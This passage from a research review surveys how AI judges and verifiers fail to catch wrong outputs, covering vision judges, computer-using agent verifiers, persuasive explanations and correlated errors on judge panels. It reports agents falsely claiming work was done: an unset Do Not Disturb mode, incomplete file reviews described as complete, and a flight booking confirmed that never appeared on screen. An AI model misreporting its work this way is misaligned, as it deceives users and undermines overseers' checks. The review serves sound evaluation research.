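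In tests of nine judges on four datasets, the detection rate was at least as high as the grounding score in 35 of the 36 combinations. In six combinations, the grounding score was below 0.20 but the detection rate was above 0.5. Someone using only the grounding score might have wrongly concluded that these judges ignored the images, and discarded them.

The clearest case was Llama 3.2 Vision on 22 science questions. It scored the correct response above the faulty copy every time, for a detection rate of 1.00, but its grounding score was 0.00. The sample is small, but a judge that guessed would get all 22 right only about once in four million attempts. Llama 3.2 Vision's detection rate on the other three datasets averaged about 0.31, so using the image on one task doesn't make a judge reliable on others.

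Missed edits may not explain this case. Khanbayov and Kurban found that on the science questions a judge's score could change without crossing the line between fail and pass, so the judge could have responded to the new image without changing its verdict. Even then it would be a poor verifier, because it gave the same verdict whether the claim was true or false and was therefore wrong for one of the two images on every question.

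Making larger changes to a chart did not raise the grounding score for three of the four judges tested, as it should have if they missed edits because the edits were hard to see. Neither score predicted how often a judge would choose a visually wrong answer from several candidates. On chart questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this 11% of the time and VisualPRM-8B 42% of the time, although VisualPRM-8B had the second-highest average grounding score of the nine judges. Developers who plan to use a judge to select answers therefore need to test it on that task.

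Khanbayov and Kurban recommend always reporting the detection rate beside the grounding score. Their argument also supports planting errors in responses, as Khan and Park and their colleagues did, rather than editing images. Planted errors test whether a judge can catch false claims about ordinary images, which it has to do in use.

### Using the image without following the question

Replacing the image with a blank one can also be a misleading test of whether a judge uses the image, though it seems simpler. The four commercial judges that Khanbayov and Kurban tested changed their verdicts 77% of the time when the image was blank, but only 57% when it was an unrelated picture. A judge may thus react strongly to a missing image without carefully checking claims against the image it has.

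*VisionQ* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) used both replacements and also changed the question. Its 309 questions come from computer vision papers. Each shows two to four methods' outputs side by side and asks which is best on one criterion, such as how completely it reconstructs a surface. The answer key is the winner claimed in the source paper, nearly always that paper's own method. Two independent raters gave this key some support, choosing the claimed winner 62.5% and 68.2% of the time on the 88 questions both were willing to decide. The best of 21 judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro, chose the claimed winner on 68.6% of all the questions, against 32.2% expected by chance.

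Vu and colleagues tested six of the judges further. When they replaced the images with blank tiles or another question's images, the judges' accuracy fell to between 26.9% and 33.0%, so the judges had clearly been using the images. But when they replaced the named criterion with "Which output is better overall?", the judges kept 86–97% of their accuracy. The judges seem to have been choosing the output that looked best in general. Alternatively, a paper's winning method may often look best on most criteria, so even a careful judge would lose little accuracy when the criterion was removed.

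The order of the outputs also affected the judges' choices. When Vu and colleagues rotated the outputs through every position, the most consistent judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, chose the same output each time on only 64.7% of questions. The smallest judge did so on 20.4%.

Only two of the six judges ever declined to answer when shown blank tiles, and neither did so on more than 8.7% of questions. If a fault in a grading system stopped images from reaching judges like these, the system could still return a nearly complete set of verdicts, and nothing in the verdicts would reveal the fault.

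### Judges that never receive the image

Some developers deliberately have a judge grade answers to visual questions from the text alone. On some benchmarks, this appears to reduce the judge's accuracy only slightly. Khanbayov and Kurban cite a 2026 study by Zou and colleagues in which giving judges the image raised their accuracy by less than 5% on VL-RewardBench, a set of paired responses. One would expect a small gain if the better response in a pair also tends to be the better written one.

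Not seeing the image probably harms a judge's grading less when the answer is easier to guess from the question. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) had five models answer the same questions with and without their images. On difficult medical exam questions, the models averaged 43% with the image and 41% without it. On questions about scanned documents, they averaged 89% with the image and 12% without it. These tests measured answering, not judging, but Krumdick and colleagues found that judges grade poorly on questions they can't answer themselves. A judge without the image would therefore probably grade the document questions worse than the medical ones.

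Ahmed and colleagues mainly study "mirages", answers that treat a missing or unrelated image as if it were the right one. In one case, a model received a blank image with a question about where the colon was most prominent, and it answered the upper right quadrant. To count mirages, the researchers tested each question with its own image, an all-black image, a wrong image of the same kind and a wrong image of a different kind. They then trained models to decline when the image did not fit the question.

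The researchers used two kinds of judge. The text-only judge, GPT-4o-mini, saw only the response and counted it as a mirage unless it expressed uncertainty about a missing or invalid image. The informed judge, GPT-5.5, also had the question and a caption of at most 12 words for each image. It accepted responses that pointed out the problem or described the image actually shown. As a check, they also gave GPT-4o-mini the informed judge's task. Human annotators labelled 420 responses without knowing the judges' verdicts.

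| Judge | Kappa with annotators | Share of its mirage verdicts that were right | Share of mirages it found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, response only | 0.47 | 48% | 96% |
| GPT-4o-mini, with question and caption | 0.79 | 78% | 92% |
| GPT-5.5, with question and caption | 0.63 | 60% | 96% |

The first two rows use the same model, so the improvement came from the extra evidence and the accompanying instructions. GPT-5.5 did worse than the smaller informed judge partly because it counted garbled responses as mirages and the annotators did not. When the researchers counted garbled responses as mirages for everyone, GPT-5.5's kappa rose to 0.84, compared with 0.65 for the text-only judge and 0.63 for the smaller informed judge.

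The text-only judge found almost all the mirages, but it also mislabeled many honest responses as mirages. Of the 136 responses from untrained models that acknowledged a black image, according to the informed judge, it called 33 mirages. It did much worse when the image was wrong but not blank, mislabeling 134 of 190 responses that acknowledged a wrong image of the same kind and 171 of 257 that acknowledged one of a different kind. Its instructions came from tests in which the image was missing, and they did not cover a reply such as "This is a street sign, not an X-ray". A judge that sees only the response also can't check whether the image really showed a street sign.

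For one version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, these errors made the improvement from training look about twice as large as it was. Training reduced the mirage rate from 74% to 15% according to the text-only judge, but from 39% to 12% according to the annotators' labels. One likely reason is that training changed the model's wording, which affected the judge's error rate. The trained model declined to answer in standard sentences such as "I can't answer this question from this image because it is blank", which the text-only judge could recognise.

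A short caption was enough for the informed judge to do better. When Ahmed and colleagues replaced the captions with the images, the judge gave the same verdict on 97.9% of 12,000 responses. Agreement was slightly lower, at 95.5%, when they used a wrong image of the same kind. Short captions worked because the judge mostly had to know what kind of picture the model had received. They would help little with the strawberries and raspberries, because a caption that names only the main subject of a picture is likely to leave out the fruit on the tablecloth.

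## Experiments on judges that cannot inspect what a computer-using agent did

A computer-using agent is a model that operates software as a person would, by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. It leaves a record of its screenshots, actions and written reasoning, and usually ends with a message about what it has done. A judge may study every screenshot and still not know whether the task succeeded, because success depends on the state of the machine, which the screenshots only partly capture. By contrast, a judge comparing strawberries with raspberries in a photograph can find the error by looking more closely.

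### What the screenshots leave out

Suppose a user asks an agent to correct a figure in a spreadsheet. The last screenshot shows the right figure, but the file on disk still has the old one because the agent never saved the change. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) mentions unsaved edits and operations that fail without a visible warning as ways a failed run can look successful. The test system in *OpenComputer* (2026) attempts a final save before it checks the result. This keeps good edits from failing the check just because they weren't saved, but the check then can't show whether the agent would have saved the file itself.

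A closed menu can hide a setting in the same way. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent asked to turn on "Do Not Disturb" mode, which silences notifications, on an Ubuntu computer. The agent opened the notification panel, where the switch was off. It tried to click the switch, but the panel closed and the next screenshot showed only the desktop. The agent reported that the mode was on, although it was still off. The screenshot might have looked much the same if the click had worked and the panel had then closed.

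Cui and colleagues had a second agent judge this run, and that agent could operate the same machine. This verifier first checked the screenshots from before and after the click, but they were inconclusive. It then took a new screenshot and saw a notification about software updates, which suggested that the mode was off but did not prove it. After opening the wrong menu, it clicked on the date and time at the top of the screen and found the switch still off. It confirmed this with several typed commands and judged the run a failure with high confidence.

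The verifier examines evidence in order of how much work it takes to gather. It starts with the final screenshot and a summary of the agent's actions, goes back to earlier screenshots if those are inconclusive, and operates the machine only if it still can't decide. A judge without access to the machine would have to stop at the desktop screenshot and decide whether to believe the agent.

### How often agents report work they did not do

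Agents' reports are a poor substitute for the missing evidence, at least on long and tedious tasks. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) had 12 models review collections of files, for example to vet mathematical proofs or audit the security of a billing service. The files were short enough for every model to read in full, the tools worked, and the researchers asked each agent to report how it had scoped its review. They then compared each report with the record of what the agent had opened, counting a file as covered if even one line unique to it had appeared in the agent's tool output.

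By this lenient standard, the agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of these incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap. It admitted the gap in only 19.6%. The share of incomplete runs with a misleading report ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

When a judge sees only the final report, it matters how often a claim of a complete review is true. More than half of these claims were false. There were 409 false claims and at most 366 true ones, because only 366 runs covered every file.

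The false claims also concealed real failures. Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files, and the runs that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, while runs that covered every file missed 32%. The runs that admitted a gap missed even more (77%), but their users had a warning. A language model sorted the reports into these categories, which it could do only because the researchers gave it the list of files each agent had covered.

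These rates don't apply to all agent work. The study has only five scenarios, which the researchers developed mainly by testing them on Claude Opus. They used large collections because smaller ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. In a separate experiment with six of the models, requiring the agent to delegate parts of the review to helper agents increased the number of complete reviews, but 83–100% of the reports on incomplete reviews were still misleading, depending on the model.

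Agents may also describe screens they never saw, much as developers have reported some models inventing tool use. Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, give an example from a joint test by the Korean and Singaporean AI safety institutes. An agent booking flights clicked "Pay" and, without checking the page, said it could see a payment confirmation, although the browser still showed the payment form. The agent clicked again, said it could see the reservation details, and created two calendar events with a reservation number and flight times. It then told the user that the booking was complete.

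A judge that opened the calendar would find both events. But the agent wrote them, so they don't independently confirm its claim, and the judge would have to check the booking site. Sometimes the record of actions is enough. In another of the institutes' tests, an agent wrote in an email that the employee handbook was attached. The judge could read the command that sent the email, saw that it included no attachment, and marked the requirement as unmet.

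### Making better use of the same recording

Judges that see only a recording accept many failed runs. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 judges using 1,302 expert-labelled runs by web-browsing agents. For every judge, at least 30% of the runs it accepted were failures. When hand-written rules accepted a run, it was a failure 16% of the time, but the rules recognised only 56% of the successful runs.

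Those judges made limited use of what they saw. Lù and colleagues gave one of them, GPT-4o mini, the agent's steps with and without the final state of the web page. Of the runs it accepted, 39% were failures when it did not see the page, 36% when it saw a screenshot, and 38% when it saw a text outline. Seeing the page mainly helped the judge recognise more of the successful runs.

Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, show how much a judge can improve without new access to the machine. Their Universal Verifier, developed mainly at Microsoft, works from the same recordings as two earlier judges. WebVoyager's judge receives the agent's final answer and the screenshots (only the last 30 if the run is long), but not the list of actions. WebJudge receives the list of actions and the screenshots it ranks most relevant, but not the final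 answer. The Universal Verifier uses both the actions and the final answer, and selects screenshots separately for each requirement of the task.

Rosset and colleagues compared the judges with human labels on 140 runs from their own dataset and 106 runs that outside annotators had labelled. They also ran the two older judges on GPT-5.2, the newer model that the Universal Verifier uses.

| Judge and model | False accepts, own dataset | False rejects, own dataset | False accepts, outside labels | False rejects, outside labels |
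|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge, GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager's judge, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |

Rosset and colleagues attribute their verifier's advantage to its design rather than its model. The table supports this only in part, because the newer model alone cut false accepts by WebVoyager's judge from 45% to 10%. However, it also made the judge stricter, and false rejects nearly doubled. On the same dataset, the Universal Verifier made fewer errors of both kinds. On the outside labels, it had fewer false accepts than the upgraded judges but slightly more false rejects, although the published rates imply that the false-reject comparison is based on fewer than 20 successful runs. The 8% from the outside labels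 is probably a better guide than the 1% from the developers' own dataset, because they had refined the verifier on that dataset.

Better requirements accounted for roughly half of the gain in agreement with people during development, more than any other change. Early versions of the judge added requirements that the user had never stated, or penalised one mistake several times. When a single model call wrote the requirements and scored the run, it tended to write requirements that the agent had already met. The final version therefore writes most requirements from the task alone, before it sees the run.

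Other changes help the verifier catch false claims. It rates every screenshot for relevance to each requirement, so it is less likely to overlook a crucial screen in the middle of a long run. It scores the run once from the agent's text and again with the screenshots, and relies on the screenshots where they conflict with the text. In one run, an agent reported that an image-captioning model had improved on a standard measure by 6.2%. The agent had opened the research paper's abstract, which gave 2.8%, and the verifier found that screenshot. The recording contained all the evidence, so a judge could have missed the error only by not looking closely enough.

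People missed such errors too. The outside annotators first labelled the runs on their own. After seeing the Universal Verifier's reasoning, they changed 34 of their verdicts on task success, 31 of them from success to failure. One annotator had given an agent credit for listing the services at parcel collection points because they sounded normal for the company, then realised that no screenshot showed them. Agreement between the annotators and the verifier rose from a kappa of 0.39 to 0.63. Some of that rise may reflect deference to the verifier, so the second set of labels is not fully independent.

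The choice of judge can greatly change an agent's benchmark score. On WebVoyager's tasks, the benchmark's own judge gave the small agent Fara-7B a success rate of 74.6%, while the Universal Verifier gave it 37.9%. Human labels can also be too generous. Rosset and colleagues rechecked 30 runs that AgentRewardBench's annotators had marked as successful and considered eight to be failures. In one, the agent was asked to find an item pictured by a desktop screenshot but picked a screenshot from a phone.

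Even a judge that read the recording better could not see whether "Do Not Disturb" was on. A strict judge could fail that run because no screenshot shows the mode switched on, but it would also have to fail a run in which the click worked and the panel then closed. This may explain some of the Universal Verifier's false rejects.

### Mistakes in the middle of a recording

A judge may have to work out states that no frame shows, even when a recording contains all the evidence. Weng and Huang (2026) tested this in *When Video Verifier Scores Mislead* with a version of the shell game. The video shows which of three cups hides an object, then a series of moves, but never shows the object again. The judge scores written accounts of where the object was after each move. In a companion task, it tracks three on-off switches.

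Some false accounts described the wrong starting point, which the opening frame contradicted. In six combinations of model and task that had passed preliminary checks, the judges scored the true account above these false ones 85–96% of the time. Other false accounts described the start and finish correctly but were wrong about what happened in between. The judges preferred the true account to those only 46–58% of the time, which is close to guessing.

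Weng and Huang then made pairs of videos with identical first and last frames. They showed the judges the same two accounts with both videos in a pair, and each account was true of only one of them. Four judges that answered immediately were right about both videos in only 2–9% of cases. Replacing the video with a written list of the moves raised this to at most 12.5%, but replacing it with a written list of the resulting positions raised it to 100%. So the judges' main difficulty was working out what each move did, not seeing it.

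Three of the judges rose to 70–100% accuracy when they wrote out their reasoning before answering, while the fourth reached 25%, the same as guessing. On 400 natural videos, where a judge first had to find the event in question, writing out the reasoning did not significantly improve any of the four and made some less accurate.

Weng and Huang chose one judge by how well it caught false statements that an event never happened, and another by how well it caught wrong details about events that did happen. The first was 8.9 percentage points less accurate at catching the wrong details. The videos did not show computer use, but a judge that reads a list of clicks and infers which settings are now on has a similar task, and a test with obvious errors could overstate how well it does this.

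### Judges that can inspect the machine

A judge with access to the machine can open a file or a menu instead of inferring what it contains. It still needs a rule for what counts as evidence, since the agent's report is usually the easiest thing to find. VeriCUA, a verifier that Sun and colleagues built at Google and the University of Hong Kong, separates *asserted* from *attested* evidence. The agent's final message is asserted evidence. So is a screenshot taken before an action, if the judge is checking what that action achieved. A later screenshot, the contents of a file or the result of a database query can be attested evidence. The judge can use asserted evidence to decide where to look, but it needs attested evidence to conclude that the agent met a requirement.

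VeriCUA first explores the machine to learn how the application stores its data, then writes a list of requirements and chooses checks for each. It counts a requirement as met only if it has attested evidence from something lasting, such as a saved file, and as unmet only if two separate checks agree. If the evidence meets neither standard, the requirement stays unknown, and VeriCUA may decline to give a verdict. The software around VeriCUA logs every check and rejects any finding that cites a check VeriCUA never ran.

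Under these rules, the agent's message about "Do Not Disturb" mode would count only as an assertion. The desktop screenshot would be attested evidence, but it does not show the switch. Whether the requirement was met would remain unknown until the verifier opened the panel or queried the setting.

Sun and colleagues compared VeriCUA with two other judges on desktop tasks (OSWorld), phone tasks (AndroidWorld) and scientific software (ScienceBoard). The screenshot judge saw only the instruction and the final screenshot. The script judge wrote a program for each task and ran it once on the machine. The table gives false-accept rates and the share of runs on which VeriCUA reached a verdict.

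| Test | Screenshot judge | Script judge | VeriCUA | Runs VeriCUA decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 27.9% | 25.9% | 13.9% | 78% |
| AndroidWorld | 15.4% | 16.9% | 7.7% | 82% |
| ScienceBoard | 24.8% | 21.7% | 5.4% | 70% |

The script judge could inspect the machine, but it accepted nearly as many failed runs as the screenshot judge did. Its programs sometimes checked the wrong place because the model had written them without first exploring the application.

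VeriCUA's false-accept rates are lower, but it leaves 18–30% of runs undecided, and these count as rejections in those rates. A developer filtering training data can discard the undecided runs, but one who needs a score for every run has to settle them some other way. When VeriCUA reached a verdict, it was right 89–95% of the time. On OSWorld, it recognised slightly fewer of the successful runs than the screenshot judge (71%, compared with 75%). Sun and colleagues estimate that it costs about ten times as much as a judge that makes a single model call.

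A further test on AndroidWorld separates the effect of access from the effect of caution. VeriCUA decided 45% of runs when it could use only the phone's screen, and 82% when it could also read files and databases. It made three false accepts either way, so the rules for evidence seem to have kept false accepts low, while access let the verifier decide more runs. In one of those runs, the user had asked for one video and the agent had recorded three. Both comparison judges passed the run, but VeriCUA found the extra clips in the phone's storage.

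The advantage was smaller when VeriCUA had only recordings. On 1,019 runs with human labels, its accuracy was 87.2%, compared with 87.0% for a single call to the same underlying model, Gemini 3 Flash, with the last five screenshots. On the hardest 284 runs, VeriCUA did much better than the single Gemini call, 70.4% to 57.0%, but a single call to a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, reached 69.7%. You et al. also found uneven gains across five judges that carry out their own checks, although their benchmarks mostly measured agreement with preferences.

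Cui and colleagues provide a closer comparison because all their judges used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on the same desktop tasks. Their published results imply that judges accepted roughly a quarter of failed runs whether they saw only the final screenshot or the last 15. The extra screenshots mainly reduced rejections of successful runs, from about 27% to 12%. The verifier that could operate the machine accepted about 11% of failed runs and rejected about 5% of successful ones. When they removed its tools for interacting with the machine, its accuracy fell to about that of the best judge that saw only recordings.

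Some apparent false accepts are errors in the benchmark's scoring. OSWorld scores each task with a script, and the scripts can be too narrow. In one task, an agent had to identify a photograph of Mount Hua and rename the file after the mountain. The script accepted "Mount Hua.jpg" and "Huashan Mountain.jpg" but rejected "Mount Huashan.jpg". Sun and colleagues found that about 18 of VeriCUA's 28 false accepts on OSWorld were runs that the scripts had wrongly failed. Correcting these errors would lower VeriCUA's false-accept rate from 13.9% to about 5%, though the other judges' rates would probably fall too.

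Access to the machine could have prevented only some of the remaining errors. *Interactive Reward Agent* (2026) describes a judge that could query the machine but did not always do so. In one case, the task was to put the video player VLC into fullscreen mode. The judge saw playback controls on the screen, took them as proof that the video was not fullscreen, and failed the run without checking the window size. In another, a user wanted Chrome to warn about dangerous websites. The agent chose the wrong level of protection within the right group of settings, and the judge gave the run full marks. Reading the setting alone would not have caught this mistake, because the judge also had to know which level the request called for.

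## Experiments on whether missed errors come with high confidence

Most of the experiments described so far measured how many wrong outputs judges pass, but not how sure the judges were. Cai and colleagues measured both for 14 judges that can read images, from a small open model to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They had GPT-5.4 mini answer 180 questions about charts, medical images and other pictures, and it got 96 wrong. Each judge saw the picture, the question and the answer, but no answer key, and chose one of four verdicts, from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct".

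On average, the judges accepted 57.6% of the wrong answers and rated 32.7% of all wrong answers "definitely correct". They therefore gave the highest confidence rating to more than half of the wrong answers they accepted. The judges answered only 52% of the questions correctly themselves, so they would probably accept fewer wrong answers on easier questions.

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, but it almost never hedged. It accepted 37 wrong answers, rating 36 "definitely correct" and one "probably correct", so rechecking only the answers it hedged on would have caught one error. GPT-5.4 mini was a less accurate judge and accepted 79 wrong answers, but it hedged on 51 of them, which made its confidence ratings more useful for finding errors.

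### What an explanation does to the verdict

Models usually explain their answers, so Cai and colleagues repeated the test with the same pictures, questions and answers, but added explanations of 80 to 100 words. Some were plain justifications written after the answer, and others were the step-by-step reasoning that GPT-5.4 mini had produced along with the answer.

| What came with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers rated "definitely correct" |
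|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42.4% | 23.3% | 32.7% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% | 41.2% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% | 37.8% |

The explanations reversed many firm verdicts. When shown an explanation, a judge that had called a wrong answer "definitely incorrect" without one accepted the same answer 36–39% of the time and called it "definitely correct" 23% of the time. Some of these reversals are noise, since vague filler text that supported no particular answer produced them 10% and 7% of the time, respectively.

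Deliberate persuasion was no better than an ordinary explanation at getting the judges to accept wrong answers. Cai and colleagues rewrote the reasoning with 41 techniques, including flattery, threats and appeals to authority, and the judges rejected 29.9% of the wrong answers. The effect depended on whether the reasoning supported the answer being judged. When the researchers attached reasoning from a different question, all 14 judges became more likely to reject the answer.

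### Separating leniency from poor discrimination

A judge can accept more wrong answers because it has become worse at recognising them or because it has become more lenient. Signal detection theory separates these two causes. It assumes that each answer gives the judge an impression of correctness, that right answers give higher impressions on average, and that the judge accepts any answer whose impression exceeds a threshold. Discriminability, d′, is the distance between the average impressions from right and wrong answers, in standard deviations. The decision criterion, c, is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between those averages, and a negative value means the judge leans towards accepting.

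Both follow from the rejection rates in the table. If W is the share of wrong answers rejected and R the share of right answers rejected, then

d′ = z(W) − z(R) and c = ½[z(W) + z(R)],

where z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area below it.

Without an explanation, z(0.424) is −0.19 and z(0.233) is −0.73, so discriminability (d′) is 0.54 and the criterion (c) is −0.46. With step-by-step reasoning, z(0.286) is −0.57 and z(0.117) is −1.19, so d′ is 0.62 and c is −0.88. The judges separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well in both conditions, but the reasoning moved their threshold 0.42 standard deviations towards acceptance. Cai and colleagues calculated the changes for each judge and found nearly the same averages, −0.45 in c and +0.09 in d′, though the change in d′ could be due to chance.

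Overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points because the shift applied to right and wrong answers alike. Explanations were only part of the problem, since a judge with a d′ of 0.54 and a neutral threshold would still be right only about 61% of the time.

If explanations mainly move the judges' threshold for accepting an answer, a stricter instruction should move it back. Cai and colleagues tried five one-sentence instructions on ten of the judges. Before these instructions were added, the judges had rejected 40.2% of wrong answers without explanations and 24.4% with persuasive ones. Telling the judges to be conservative raised the rejection rate with persuasive explanations to 30.4%, and telling them to work out their own answer first raised it to 27.5%. Warning them that the explanation might be biased or persuasive, or having them summarise it, changed the rate by at most one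 percentage point.

The conservative instruction also made the judges reject more right answers (14.3%, up from 11.3%), and discriminability stayed between 0.51 and 0.55. The instruction therefore moved the threshold about a third of the way back without helping the judges see which answers were wrong. Its effect varied widely between judges. Gemma 3-12B's rejection rate for wrong answers rose by 22.7 percentage points, while InternVL3.5-8B's fell by one point.

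### Judges that resisted, and judges without a picture

Two judges did not become more lenient when answers came with explanations. Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 61.5% of wrong answers without an explanation and 63.5% with step-by-step reasoning. Its threshold moved slightly towards rejection whether the text supported the answer or was only filler, so it seems to have given little weight to the explanations' content. GPT-5.6 Luna's rejection rate rose from 28.1% to 34.4% because it got better at telling right answers from wrong ones when any explanation, even filler, was included. With step-by-step reasoning, Luna still accepted about two thirds of the wrong answers and Pro more than a third.

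Knowing the answer only partly protected the other judges from persuasive explanations. On 70 easy questions, which the judges answered correctly 93% of the time, these explanations lowered the rate at which they rejected wrong answers from 84% to 77%. This is consistent with Park and colleagues' finding that response anchoring accounted for more than half of small judges' failures on visual errors.

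Cai and colleagues also replaced the pictures with blank images for 11 judges. Discriminability fell in 40 of 44 combinations of judge and type of explanation, so the judges had been using the pictures. But explanations increased leniency even more when the judges had no picture to check them against. With blank images, the judges accepted 40% of the wrong answers when given no explanation and 66% when given step-by-step reasoning.

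The main experiment may understate the effect in ordinary use because it presented the answer and the explanation in separate fields, while most models write them as one response. When Cai and colleagues merged them for six open judges, explanations raised the average rating of wrong answers by 20 to 23 points out of 100, compared with about 14 in the original format. On the other hand, the main experiment ran the commercial judges at their lowest reasoning settings. Having the open judges reason before giving a verdict reduced the rise to 10 to 12 points, which suggests more reasoning helps a little.

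### When every judge on a panel agrees

Developers often use several judges and treat agreement as a sign that a verdict is safe to rely on. *JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) tested this with three small judges from different companies: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B. The study took true claims from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, and changed a number or a name in each. One altered claim moved the release of the film *Pacific Rim* from July 12 to July 14, 2013, and another gave Steve Jobs the birth date of Bill Gates. All three judges, which saw the claims without any source, accepted both of these.

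If judges make mistakes independently, the chance that all three accept a false claim is the product of their individual false-accept rates. Zhou and Lin compared this prediction with the actual rate, using only altered claims that GPT-4o had recognised as false.

| What was changed | False claims | All three judges accepted | Expected if independent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A number | 214 | 15.9% | 5.1% | 3.13 |
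| A name | 286 | 3.1% | 0.17% | 18.13 |

The larger ratio comes from only about nine claims, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one. The judges unanimously accepted more claims with a wrong number, about 34. They may share errors because some claims are harder for all of them, and the GPT-4o filter only partly rules this out. Whatever the cause, a shared error is equally hard for someone relying on the panel to notice.

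A unanimous verdict was much weaker evidence than it seemed. In tests where half the claims were false, the published rates imply that 42% of unanimous acceptances were wrong for altered numbers and 8% for altered names. With the same judges and only one false claim in ten, those shares would fall to about 8% and 1%.

### Why escalating disagreements misses these errors

A common way to save money is to pay for a careful check only when the judges disagree. This misses any false claim that all the judges accept. In Zhou and Lin's test with altered numbers, the majority vote passed 42.7% of the false claims. Checking the disagreements against a trusted reference reduced this to 20.1%, and all three judges had accepted every false claim that still passed.

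Checking every claim that the majority accepted, including the unanimous ones, removed all the false accepts. It took 454 extra model calls per test, compared with 420 for checking the disagreements. But this method never revisits true claims that the panel wrongly rejected, and it accepted 58% of true claims, compared with 76% when checking the disagreements.

References worked perfectly there partly because each one directly contradicted the altered detail. Zhou and Lin also tried 190 false scientific claims, with published abstracts as the references. All three judges accepted 10 of the claims without the abstracts. When given the abstracts, they never all accepted the same claim, although each judge still accepted between 2% and 6%. Checking accepted claims against evidence from a simple keyword search still reduced false accepts from 21.1% to about 2%. But the share of true claims accepted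 fell from 59.5% to about 33%, because the search often missed the relevant sentence.

Without references, a panel of larger judges, with two 70-billion-parameter-class models and Gemma 2 27B, unanimously accepted 21 of the same 190 false claims, twice as many as the small panel. It also accepted more of the true claims (73%, compared with 59%), so part of the increase may come from leniency. Checking the accepted claims against the abstracts reduced the larger panel's false accepts from 44 to 2.

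A reference can also make a judge miss an error that can be detected without outside evidence. Zhou and Lin built a control set of 300 claims that contradicted themselves. A hypothetical example is a claim that a woman born in 1950 died in 1940. The panel's majority vote accepted about 1% of these claims without references and 14% with them. The instructions for judging with references asked whether the claim was consistent with the reference, so the judges may have compared the two texts without checking whether the claim made sense. Using references only to recheck claims the panel had already accepted without them avoided this problem, because a claim then had to pass both tests.

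### Why different models make the same mistakes

The pattern holds on larger panels. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* tested nine models from seven developers on 1,000 pairs of sentences, where the task was to say whether the first sentence supports, contradicts or leaves open the second. It estimates the number of independent judges that would provide as much information as the panel:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

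where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the answer is 2.18. Even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would be worth only about 2.6 votes.

The judges were still more accurate when they were unanimous. All nine gave the same label to 319 pairs and were right on 90.9% of them, compared with 72.0% for the majority vote on all pairs. Independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right on 99.99% of the pairs they agreed on unanimously. The 29 or so unanimous errors are confident undetected errors by the definition used here, though some are debatable because the correct label was the majority choice of 100 people and the sample deliberately included pairs on which people disagreed.

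*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, while random choices among the wrong options would have matched a third of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

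Shared errors can cause false accepts. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading the others, this overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because any mistake they shared with the judge counted as correct. It also understated the accuracy of stronger models by marking them down where only the judge was wrong.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found a similar bias in judges that graded free-text answers without an answer key. The researchers measured similarity as how often two models agree, minus the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy. All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after controlling for the models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's,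 although Llama scored higher than Qwen2.5-7B on multiple-choice versions of the same questions (51%, compared with 41%). The paper also found that models' mistakes became more alike as their capabilities grew.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) suggests that the problem persists. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but there was no way to tell which one from the votes.

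Multiple-choice tests may exaggerate how often models share errors. The wrong options are often designed to be tempting, and a mistake in the answer key would make every capable model look wrong in the same way. The altered FEVER claims had neither feature, but judges still accepted the same ones more often than chance would predict.

### When confidence scores help

A judge's confidence can be measured from the words it uses or from the probability the model assigns to its verdict, but neither is reliable by default. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) describes it as an established finding that judges systematically express more confidence than their accuracy justifies. In *VERDI*, Qi, Dantsev and Sun (2026) found that the probabilities are often useless when a judge fills in a structured form, because nearly all of them exceed 0.999.

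Qi and colleagues used AUROC to measure how well a judge's confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Three Qwen3.5 judges scored from 0.32 to 0.49, which means they tended to be more confident when they were wrong. Rechecking their least confident verdicts would have caught fewer errors than rechecking verdicts at random.

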